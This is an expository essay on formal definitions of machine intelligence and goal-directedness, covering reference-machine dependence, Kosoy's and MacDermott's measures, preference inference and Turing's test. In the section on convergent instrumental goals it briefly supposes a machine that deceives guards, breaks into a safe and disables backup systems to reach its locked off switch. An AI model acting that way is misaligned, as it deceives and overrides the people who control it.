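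Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it has learned much, so it may never lose its initial bias. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible whatever machine it uses. However, it has to try actions that it expects to be disastrous. An agent can also meet the same standard by entering a trap where no agent could do well. More exploration can only reduce the effect of the agent's own machine, and doesn't change the evaluator's weights.

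### Rankings that hold on every machine

Theorists usually avoid choosing a machine by proving only theorems that hold for all universal machines, a practice that *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes and adopts. We could likewise call one agent more intelligent than another only if it scores higher on every universal machine.

This fails because, as another of Leike and Hutter's theorems shows, every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no rival can beat it in some environments without losing to it in others. Suppose two agents make definite choices and at some point act differently after the same history. We can build an environment that reproduces this history, then always rewards the first agent and never rewards the second. The first agent does better there even if it is hopeless at everything else.

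Hibbard's construction can give nearly all the effective weight to that one environment. So for any two such agents, some reference machine ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. If a ranking had to hold for every machine, no agents could be compared.

### Equal weights

Weighting all environments equally might avoid favouring any of them, but this is impossible for an infinite list. Hibbard pointed out that the real universe may be finite. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that it contains no more than 10^90 bits of information. Hibbard therefore replaced programs with finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and no other memory.

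He then proved a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and none returns to an earlier state during the test, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

A small example shows why. An agent has two buttons and plays two rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 in each. A machine specifies the reward for each button in each round, so it has four entries, and there are 16 possible machines. Whichever button the agent presses first, eight of the machines give a reward of 1. Of those eight, four also give a reward of 1 in the second round, whichever button it presses then. The first reward therefore doesn't help the agent predict the second, so a careful learner and a random one both average 0.5 per round.

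The ban on returning to an earlier state is essential. If a machine could return to one, pressing the same button there would bring the same reward, and an agent could use its memory to get more reward. Hibbard argues that the real universe meets this condition, because by the second law of thermodynamics its exact state never recurs. People can still learn, because similar situations usually have similar results.

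A useful measure must therefore favour environments where the past is some guide to the future. The theorem doesn't determine which regularities to favour. One option is to prefer short programs, but which programs are short depends on the reference machine.

### Small, symmetric or agreed machines

Nobody would choose Hibbard's chess machine or the dogmatic prior by accident. The proofs show that bad machines exist, but they don't show that ordinary programming languages would rank agents differently. Legg and Veness got much the same ranking when they varied their BF machine, though they tested only variations on one language. So it seems reasonable to allow only simple machines.

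We could make this exact by requiring short programs that translate in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The limit on program length might also have to be very tight to exclude dogmatic machines. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The length of the translation in the other direction depends, up to a constant, on the length of the descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. "Always do nothing" is about as short as a policy can be, so a limit that allowed both LISP and Python would probably allow this dogmatic machine too.

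Another approach is to look for a property that any good machine should have. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) let rewards range from −1 to 1 and propose *symmetry* as such a property. A machine is symmetric if an environment's complexity never changes when the sign of all its rewards is reversed. On such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards always scores zero. Deep Blue would score zero because it would keep trying to win at chess even where winning is punished.

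Alexander and colleagues add some support for this property by proving that two versions of it are equivalent. The weaker version requires a score of zero for every agent that would behave the same if rewards and punishments were swapped. The stronger version requires that an agent and its *dual*, which seeks punishments as the agent seeks rewards, always have opposite scores. An agent could toss a coin at the start and then act throughout as either the original agent or its dual. Swapping rewards and punishments would not change this combined agent's behaviour, so it scores zero under the weaker version. Its score is also the average of the other two agents' scores, so those must be opposite, as the stronger version requires.

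Symmetry rests on a mild prior judgement about intelligence, that an agent which ignores all feedback has none. The larger problem is that symmetry rules out so little. Alexander and Hutter can make any machine symmetric with the same sign-changing first bit that Legg and Veness used. If a machine favours a long series of chess games, its symmetric version gives equal weight to that series and to the same series with the sign of every reward reversed, and it still gives other environments hardly any weight.

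People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. They could keep writing in their own languages and use interpreters to translate. This would make published scores comparable. But the choice of machine can determine which of two agents is more intelligent, unlike the choice of a length for the metre, which doesn't affect which of two sticks is longer.

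Alexander and Hutter suggest that the measure's dependence on the reference machine might even be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. The measure then works well for that purpose, but the evaluator has to say in advance which abilities count.

### Müller's search for natural computers

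Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) is the most ambitious attempt to remove the choice of reference machine. He starts with a string of a million random coin tosses. Given a randomly written program, an ordinary computer prints this string with a probability of about 2^(-1,000,000). A second computer prints it whenever its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the second computer deletes the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This makes it universal too, but it prints the string with a probability of more than a half.

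Most people would call the second computer unnatural. Müller tried to express this mathematically by comparing how easily the two imitate each other. The second computer needs one extra digit to imitate the first, while the first needs about a million extra digits to imitate the second. Perhaps unnatural computers are in general the ones that are hard for other computers to imitate.

To apply this to all computers at once, he imagined a random walk among them. We feed random digits to a universal computer. After each digit, the universal computer treats the remaining input exactly as some computer would, and the walk moves to that computer. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, that share would be a natural weight. Averaging K or probabilities with these weights would remove the dependence on any one machine.

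But the walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which the i-th turns into the next, a slightly altered copy of itself, with probability 1 − 2^(-i). A walk that enters the chain at the start has at least a 28 per cent chance of never leaving.

Some smaller sets of computers do give stable weights, but Müller argues that this doesn't single out one natural set, because we can always rename the outputs. Suppose a set works, and we alter every computer in it to print the million coin tosses wherever it would have printed a million zeros, and the zeros wherever it would have printed the coin tosses. The altered computers imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so their set works equally well, but in it the coin tosses are as simple as the zeros were in the original set.

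He concludes that all attempts to remove the dependence on a machine must fail for the same reason. His argument is convincing against methods that use only the relations between computers. Someone has to decide which string stands for which thing, and facts about people or the physical world may give good reasons for the choice.

### One clearly simplest answer

The C-Test handles the problem for each item separately, accepting a letter series only if every rival rule is clearly more complex than the intended one. Changing the machine could raise the intended rule's complexity by at most c bits and lower a rival's by at most c, so the answer stays the same if every rival is more complex by over 2c bits.

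Gaps that large are hard to get. A rival rule can always match the intended one up to the last visible letter and then diverge, and specifying where it diverges takes only a few extra bits. Lengthening the series hardly helps, since specifying a position ten times as far along takes only about three more bits. An interpreter for a real programming language is far longer than these few bits. A contrived machine could also have a one-digit program for 2, 4, 6, 8, 58, which would make 58 the simplest continuation.

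The invariance theorem therefore can't guarantee the answer key. The better support for the key is that people found the items harder as their calculated difficulty rose. But relying on this evidence amounts to choosing a machine whose measure of simplicity is close to the human one. The method also addresses only which answers are correct. It doesn't determine how much each item should count, and most interactive environments have no single correct answer.

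### Weights from the world we live in

Hibbard gave up on a purely abstract weighting and proposed environments written in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on program length. Actions and observations would be numbers, so an agent could expect 20.1 degrees to be much like 20. He thought a measure's usefulness would depend on how its weights for environments are abstracted from our world.

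Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, builds the choice of weights into the definition. His *pragmatic general intelligence* is relative to one distribution over environments and another over goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives the full formula. Leaving out the time allowed for each goal, it is

Π(π) = sum over environments μ and goals g of ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g).

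Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment, and V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal. A second version also divides by the computing resources used. Legg and Hutter's weights are a special case, so the formula doesn't determine which reference machine to use. It does let us use observed frequencies as weights instead of deriving them from a machine.

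Counting how often situations occur is an improvement, since anyone can do it without first having a concept of intelligence. But someone has to decide where to count. Most of the universe by volume is nearly empty space, where there is little to achieve. If we count situations in an office, a clerk will probably outrank a forager, and in a rainforest the order may be reversed. Counting the situations that people meet also favours people, because they designed the doors, keyboards and road signs to suit themselves.

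A more automatic method would start with all machines and use data to choose among them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives every universal machine some weight and updates the weights on a set of observed sequences. If the true source starts with a weight of one in a million, the method's total excess error is less than 20 bits, however many sequences there are. Over 10,000 sequences, that averages less than 0.002 bits per sequence.

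The starting weights still matter in principle. Young proves that mixing all universal machines produces the same class of priors as using them one at a time, so choosing a mixture amounts to choosing a machine. With enough data, the choice hardly affects predictions about the source of that data. An evaluator could use this method to learn which environments are common, but would still have to choose the data.

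### An agent inside its environment

Legg and Hutter keep the agent and the environment separate, so the agent can think for as long as it likes and nothing can damage it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, instead make the agent a part of the world. The environment stores the agent's program and memory, can alter or destroy them, and carries out all the agent's computations. The score of an initial program π1 is

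V(π1) = expected value, under ρ, of the sum over t of γ_t × u(π1, ..., πt).

The distribution ρ describes how the world develops, πt is the state of the agent's part of the world at time t, u is a utility function, and γ_t sets how much each moment counts. There is no separate sum over environments. An evaluator who knew the laws of our universe could use them as ρ, and the formula would no longer need a reference machine.

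One of their examples is a world made of cells on a grid, which switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart. An agent that takes too long to work out how to avoid a glider gets hit, so the measure needs no separate limit on computing time, but it does need a limit on the length of the initial program.

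In practice nobody knows ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal distribution and adjusting it to include everything we know about the world. Where our knowledge runs out, the probabilities still come from the universal distribution, so they depend on the choice of reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a later theory of agents inside their environments, also assumes a fixed reference machine.

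Embedding also makes it harder to separate the agent from the rest of the world. After the first step, the agent's pattern may spread, drift across the grid or merge with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring can still calculate a score, because u can refer to any part of the world, such as the heart or the total number of live cells. But the evaluator supplies u, and the program needn't contain it in any form. The same initial square of cells could score well at keeping its heart intact and badly at filling the grid.

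## Whose goals: attributing aims to a system

An evaluator who supplies the utility function, as Orseau and Ring do, measures how well a system serves that function, regardless of the system's own goals. An AI that cares only about paperclips, and runs paperclip factories on three continents, scores no higher than a stone if we count the staples it makes. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same fault, because it counts only reward. A chimpanzee rewarded with bananas may press buttons at random once it is full, however well it understands the task. The extreme case is AIXI's dual, which seeks punishments as skilfully as AIXI seeks rewards. On a symmetric reference machine, it gets the lowest score of any agent.

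If we instead score each system by its own goals, and read those goals off its behaviour, everything succeeds. For any behaviour, we can define a utility function that is 1 for the history that occurred and 0 for every other. By that standard, even a stone lying in a field perfectly achieves its goal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used such functions to argue that maximising some utility function can't be what makes a system goal-directed.

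Physics offers a less contrived example. The *action* of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the time the journey takes. Over short enough stretches, a planet follows the path with the least action of all those that join the same two points in the same time. The action is easier to calculate for a one-kilogram puck that slides 10 metres across frictionless ice in 2 seconds. At a steady 5 metres per second, its action is 25 joule-seconds. If it spent one second at 4 metres per second and the other at 6, it would cover the same distance in the same time with an action of 26 joule-seconds.

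A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent by that measure. If we say a planet wants to minimize action, its optimization power is infinite, because no other path is as good and a single path out of a continuum has a default probability of zero.

### Goals that shorten the description

Most attempts to escape this dilemma draw on Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The *design stance* assumes that the thing works as its designer intended. It lets someone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, but it fails if the clock no longer works as designed,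 for example because it has been filled with liquid helium.

The *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. This almost always works for people, and it works for most animals and chess computers. Dennett also applies it to a thermostat, to apple trees that blossom when they "conclude" that it is spring, and to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best.

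Dennett holds that any system is a true believer if the intentional strategy, which makes predictions from beliefs and desires, predicts its behaviour reliably and "voluminously". Lightning presumably fails the second condition, because attributing to it a wish to reach the ground predicts little else about it. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he compares an Earthling who uses this strategy with a Martian who charts every physical path. The Earthling's success would look like fate to anyone without the strategy, because the predicted outcome occurs despite countless physical accidents.

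In 2016, the AI researcher Richard Sutton proposed a definition of intelligence that incorporates this idea, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton started from John McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of the system that way. A system's intelligence therefore depends partly on the observer.

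*Measuring Optimization Power* measures how useful it is to attribute a goal to a system by how much this shortens a description of what the system did. Suppose one person writes to another to report everything the system did. The writer may begin with the system's goal and its power to achieve it, and should do so if this shortens the rest of the message by more than the length it adds. For example, listing a driver's ten three-way choices on the route to the airport takes almost 16 bits, so listing them for twenty trips from different addresses takes about 317. If both people have a map, and "he takes the quickest way to the airport" takes 60 bits, stating the goal saves more than 250 bits.

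A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify as having a goal. "The coin always wants to land heads" is shorter than a record of a thousand flips, but "the coin always lands heads" is shorter still. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that leaves out the goal. We also can't say that a coin wanted whatever irregular sequence it produced in thirty flips, because stating that goal takes about thirty bits and saves only thirty. The planet doesn't qualify either. Newton's law predicts its path from its present position and velocity, while the least-action description needs the same physics and replaces the velocity with the planet's final position.

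Yudkowsky concedes that this criterion concerns the observer's knowledge. A sufficiently powerful mind could treat a human brain as a machine with moving parts and would not need to mention goals.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a probability. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Both descriptions start with a probability of a half. After watching the system's behaviour b, Bayes' rule gives

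P(agent | b) = A(b) / (A(b) + D(b)).

D(b) is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a set of devices, each with its own prior weight. A(b) is the corresponding average over a set of utility functions. For each utility function, the agent is assumed to take the best action in every situation with probability 1 − ε and otherwise to err at random. Averaging over all values of ε from 0 to 1 removes the need to choose one.

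The result therefore depends on two sets and two priors. For devices, Orseau and colleagues consider a simplicity prior. But a program that plans for any given goal is itself a device of fixed length, so describing an agent as a device adds at most that program's length to the description. A *speed prior*, which also penalises long computations, solves this problem but creates another. The agent description is not penalised for the computation its planning requires, so almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on utility functions, so that one with a description of n bits gets a weight of 2^(-2n) instead of 2^(-n).

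Their experiment was much simpler. A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what lay in front of it, which still allowed about 10^14 different deterministic devices. An agent's goal could be any one of the four balloons.

| What the triangle did | Likelier description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
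| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |

The triangle's slow journey to the blue balloon gives better odds that it had a goal than its direct journey to the magenta balloon, because the slow journey was longer and supplied more evidence. So the probability reflects how sure we can be that the triangle had a goal, and is a poor measure of how well the triangle pursued that goal.

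In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single goal assumed throughout, the comparison strongly favoured the device description. With occasional changes of goal allowed, it favoured the agent description by an even larger margin. The result depends just as much on which goals are listed. Someone might say that the wall-follower wanted to avoid walls, but the method couldn't test that goal because it was not among the four listed.

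### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of how much a goal explains. It assigns a policy π both a utility function U and a prior ζ over environments, which plays the part of the agent's beliefs. The policy has a *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if we can choose U and ζ so that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

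C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ0‖ζ) + g.

C measures complexity, ζ0 is a simplicity prior over environments, and D is the KL divergence, which here penalises contrived beliefs. If the goal takes 1,000 bits, the penalty on beliefs is 500, and the simplest equally successful policy takes 6,000, then g is 4,500.

This keeps goals made to fit a policy from scoring highly. Suppose we give π a utility function that rewards exactly what π does. That function has to contain the whole policy, so C(U) is about as large as C(π). Since π is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as π, g can't be more than about zero. A stone also scores close to zero, because "do nothing" is such a short policy that no goal could be much shorter.

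C has to include more than length, since a short program can pursue almost any goal by exhaustive search. Kosoy therefore adds the memory a policy needs and the logarithm of the time it takes, both to run and to prepare, each multiplied by a weight that determines how much credit computation gets. With a weight of 1, searching 2^n possibilities adds about as much to C as storing n bits. Examining all of perhaps 10^120 chess games would add only about 400 bits for running time. If memory had zero weight, even perfect chess would therefore score only several hundred bits more than the length of the search procedure.

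If we fix U and ζ, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and 2^(-C) as the default distribution. Kosoy also gives a version that ignores time and memory and uses only K. Changing the reference machine alters this version of g by at most a constant, whereas a badly chosen machine can give AIXI a very low score under Legg and Hutter's measure. The constant could still reverse the order of two agents with similar scores. Computing g also requires ruling out every simpler policy that does as well, and Kosoy left open how hard that is.

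### A mouse and its cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with guesses at random. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function and list every level of expected utility that the system could reach.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and a degree of competence.
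3. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

If π is the system's actual policy and π′ ranges over the policies from the second step, the score is

max over π′ of the expected value under π of Σ [log π′(action) − log(1/number of options)],

where the sum covers all the system's decisions.

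In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is a policy that does the same. With natural logarithms, its accuracy is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or exactly one bit. The baseline is a mouse that moves at random, so, unlike Demski's, it doesn't require anyone to forget what they know about the mouse's skill.

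A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

When the goal is unknown, the score is the highest one found over a class of utility functions. The test case was a simulated agent that crossed a windy grid beside a cliff. As the goal grew from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, since more policies now succeeded and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

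The class of utility functions also needs a limit, because any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on chosen variables, such as positions on the grid. They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on this choice, and that an agent may score low because the variables leave out what it pursues. They treat the score as a measure of evidence for a goal, so a low score needn't mean that a system has none.

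In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such a measure cannot be objective. Some of their cases are fairly easy to answer. If there is no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. The formula gives every mouse zero in these cases, which seems right for a measure of evidence.

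Their better objection is that many goals fit the same movements. The mouse may want to get this piece of cheese, get any cheese, relieve its hunger, or keep the cheese from another mouse. We could test some of these by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but each answer would suggest finer distinctions to test. Goals are even harder to identify when other agents are involved. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it can't tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

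### Good at losing or bad at winning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises that last ambiguity. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

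Suppose a woman always beats her rival at chess and always loses to her young nephew. At least six explanations predict all her moves.

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To beat her rival and please her nephew | Sensibly |
| To win every game | Sensibly against her rival, badly against her nephew |
| Nothing | From a fixed rule, regardless of her wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | By picking the move she likes most |
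| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | By picking the move she likes least |
| To lose to her rival and disappoint her nephew | By doing the opposite of what would work |

Watching more games doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and they prove that any reward function can still fit her behaviour, given a suitable planner. Whatever somebody did to serve her interests, some reward function compatible with her behaviour would make their loss at least half the largest possible.

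Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice. Suppose her complete policy has a K of a million bits. Every explanation produces that policy, so none can be much shorter than a million bits. The fixed rule, the love of exactly those moves and the hatred of them each add only a few bits to the policy, so all three are close to the minimum. The last explanation in the table is the first with a minus sign on the wants and another on the planning, so the two are about equally simple.

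This assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the minimum, because it has to specify each bias exactly. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgements may change with the order of the questions. So an explanation contains choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

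A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that this reasoning would also discredit physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. We could propose empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that ever happens, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Yet many people trust that favoring simpler theories will lead them to the right laws. The critic added that the sensible explanation, however complex, may be the shortest way to generate the woman's policy. The odd explanations would then be slightly longer because they would have to contain it.

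This is a good reply to the informal part of the argument. An explanation can contain more information than the policy without being much longer than the policy's shortest program, so the difficulty of describing human biases proves little. In later discussion, Armstrong agreed that two bits of information would exclude the three odd pairs, but expected others almost as odd to replace them. Another participant pointed out that physics is different because the universe may really run on simple laws, whereas people probably don't have a reward function in their heads, so there may be no true split to find.

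The version with two minus signs is harder to rule out. If the signs add ten bits to its description, simplicity favours the sensible version by about 1,000 to 1. But an engineer may write a program that minimises a loss as readily as one that maximises a reward, and in a language built around losses, the sensible version could be the one that needs the minus signs. A change of reference machine can easily reverse a difference of ten bits.

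How intelligent we judge the woman to be depends on which explanation we accept. If she wants to please her nephew, she plays skilfully in every game, but if she wants to win, she has a strange weakness. To infer her goals, we have to assume how well she pursues them, which we can't judge without knowing her goals.

The formal measures all make such an assumption. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent's errors are random, so a player who wanted to win but always fell for the same trap might appear to want to lose. Kosoy considers only goals that the policy serves well, which excludes the doubly negated explanation by definition. MacDermott and colleagues treat the cheese-lover and the cheese-hater alike unless someone adds a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and argue that people must share many of them because they often agree about one another's wishes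 and mistakes. But a measure based on people's judgements of rationality can't independently support those judgements.

### Goals that almost any agent would pursue

A 2025 LessWrong post proposes measuring intelligence without identifying an agent's final goal. A paperclip maker and a staple maker want different things, but both can use energy, materials and better technology. Acquiring these is a *convergent instrumental goal*, one that helps with almost any final goal. The post suggests that an agent is intelligent "to the extent it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals". As in Legg and Hutter's measure, "tends to" means across many environments, so bad luck in one of them doesn't count against the agent.

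This resolves the case of the staples, since the paperclip maker gets credit for its power stations whatever it builds with them. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that lends the idea some support. If an agent's actions can affect its final goal only through some intermediate state, it is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the goal. The goal-directedness of an agent with plans for next week therefore shows in how it affects tomorrow, and we needn't wait until next week to see it. But the theorem concerns one agent's intermediate aims, and doesn't show that they are convergent, which would require them to serve most final goals.

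Saying that an action serves most final goals requires a distribution over those goals. Suppose an agent can go through a left door to one final state or a right door to a choice of three. If each state gets a random utility between 0 and 1, the best state is behind the right door three times in four, so going right is convergent. If we describe the three states on the right as one, each door is equally likely to lead to the best state. If we instead assign random utilities to complete histories, and every action leaves the same number of histories open, no first action serves more goals than any other. No action is then convergent, much as nothing was worth learning in Hibbard's equally weighted environments.

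The post acknowledges the difficulty and cites Bertrand's paradox. A goal chosen at random from those that make sense in quantum mechanics may seem very peculiar to an agent that thinks in Newtonian terms. A distribution based on the goals people actually have would avoid this, but it would make intelligence relative to people. Money would then be useful for a wide range of goals, and the foolish king would again do better than the brilliant peasant unless they started with the same resources. Bacteria are another awkward case, because they find energy, survive and multiply in an enormous range of environments.

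The proposal does not cover question answering. A system that answers one question and stops has no use for power stations, and it acquires nothing even if it correctly proves a difficult theorem. One commenter objected that convergent goals make sense only over several turns, while intelligence ought to apply to any game. The post's author replied that the important cases, such as inventing new technology, take many turns. For a single question, one could measure accuracy, but then a system that understood the question and deliberately answered wrongly would count as unintelligent, which is the same problem as in the staples example.

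An agent that wants to die as quickly as possible also gets a low score. The post accepts this and calls the goal especially unintelligent. That seems right for a machine that only has to press its own off switch. But if its owners have locked the switch away, and it has to deceive guards, open a safe and disable backup systems, the machine may need as much ingenuity as one that wants to keep running. It still ends with no energy, resources or future. We could give it credit for the tools it acquired on the way, but then its score would depend on when we measured it.

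Less extreme goals also affect the score. A very impatient agent spends its energy at once and scores below a patient one, even if both plan perfectly for what they want. The post also describes agents that wrongly believe in Newtonian physics but might score unusually high because the arrangements of matter they want happen to be, unknown to them, quantum computers. A measure meant to ignore final goals would thus give higher scores for some goals than for others.

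A commenter suggested measuring instead how many different goals a system could reach if given them. We could then assess the machine that wants to die by setting it another task and seeing how well it did. This works if one part of the system holds the goal and another part plans, as in a route planner when we type in a new address. The post doubts that a mouse's brain is built like this. The brain may store only learned values for situations, each of which depends on the values of the situations it leads to. If a starting point leads to a left branch worth 3 and a right branch worth 5, the starting point must be worth 5. Reducing the right branch to 1 means reducing the starting point to 3 as well, and so on back through every situation that leads there. An experimenter who changed only some of these values could make the mouse act wastefully, and would then be testing a less capable mouse.

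## Do the definitions report what humans judge intelligent?

Critics usually reject a formal measure of intelligence by pointing to a case where its result seems absurd. The kitchen freezer that scored 4 × 10^21 bits, for instance, counts against a measure only because people don't consider freezers intelligent. This kind of appeal to human judgement may rest on any of three claims:

- *The meaning claim*: "intelligent" means whatever people would judge intelligent.
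- *The evidence claim*: intelligence is something else, but people's judgements are our evidence about it, so we should check measures against them.
- *The settings claim*: the mathematics leaves some settings open, such as the list of outcomes and the weights of environments, and people's judgements and interests should determine them.

Under the meaning claim, the freezer isn't intelligent and no argument could show otherwise. Under the evidence claim, its score is a strong reason to distrust the measure, but a successful enough theory could still change people's minds, as zoology did about whether whales are fish. Under the settings claim, the score comes from counting microstates as outcomes and isn't an error, and someone who cares about food rather than molecules can use a different list of outcomes.

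### Turing's judges

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test that relies on human judgement, a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. As Legg and Hutter describe it, if judges can't tell, we must conclude that the machine is intelligent. Choi notes that Turing offered the game instead of a definition, but anyone who accepts the meaning claim could treat something like it as a definition.

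The meaning claim has a good deal in its favour. What a word means depends on how people use it, and people used "intelligent" long before anyone wrote a formula for it. A human judge can also ask about anything, from chess to a quarrel between friends, so nobody has to list outcomes, weight environments or pick a reference machine.

A common objection to Turing's game is that a machine can lose by being too capable. Legg and Hutter point out that it has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors. In one contest, a judge mistook a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". But the judges had been asked who was human. If they had been asked who was intelligent, they would probably have rated the Shakespeare expert very highly.

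The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed a test that keeps the human standard but needs no human judges. It scores a program by how far it can compress ordinary text, which depends on how well it predicts the next character. In 2007, according to Legg and Hutter, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character and people about 1. At those rates, a person's predictions would give a 1,000-character passage a probability about 2^500 times as high as the program's would. A program that predicted dialogue extremely well could give the replies a person might give, so it could also win Turing's game. Developers have since trained large language models to do this kind of prediction.

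Turing's game now plays a small part in arguments about AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence. It cites evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game, and its evidence about Astra itself comes from newer tests of mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar puzzles.

A harder problem for the meaning claim is that people change their minds about what takes intelligence. Legg and Hutter mention feats of memory and calculation, which people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence but which are trivial for a computer. Under the meaning claim, a machine that multiplied large numbers could have been intelligent in one century and not in the next, without the machine changing. A defender might answer that people changed their minds because they learned that multiplication needs only a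 simple procedure. That answer implies that the earlier judges were mistaken, which is impossible if their judgement determines what the word means.

### Block's machine

Ned Block's look-up table machine raises the same difficulty within a single conversation. His argument runs as follows:

1. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways.
2. In principle, somebody could write down a sensible reply for each of them.
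3. A machine that merely looked up these replies would pass Turing's test.
4. Such a machine works nothing out, so it isn't intelligent.
5. Passing the test is therefore not enough for intelligence.

Nobody could build the machine. Choi calculates that 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would require 10^400 stored replies, or about 10^403 bits, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But the machine is logically possible, and Legg and Hutter concede that it is as much a problem for their own measure as for Turing's test, since both consider only outward behaviour.

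They reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a huge table. An agent with very high universal intelligence can solve a very wide range of problems, and that is what matters to them. They give a similar answer to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook without understanding Chinese. If understanding affects performance, their measure already includes its effects, and if it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care about it.

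This is a reasonable position for someone who wants to build capable machines. It is less convincing as an account of what people mean by "intelligent", because most people who looked inside Block's machine would probably stop calling it intelligent. Legg and Hutter can accept that their concept differs from the ordinary one here, but then they can't also rely on ordinary judgements when they agree with the formula. They might answer that intuitions about a table larger than the universe are unreliable, since people have only experienced small look-up tables, like phone books.

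Other theorists have changed the measure to fit the intuition, abandoning the idea that only behaviour counts. David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that Turing's test also require the machine to hold a compressed representation of its subject. Choi divides by description length for the same purpose, which reduces the machine's score almost to zero.

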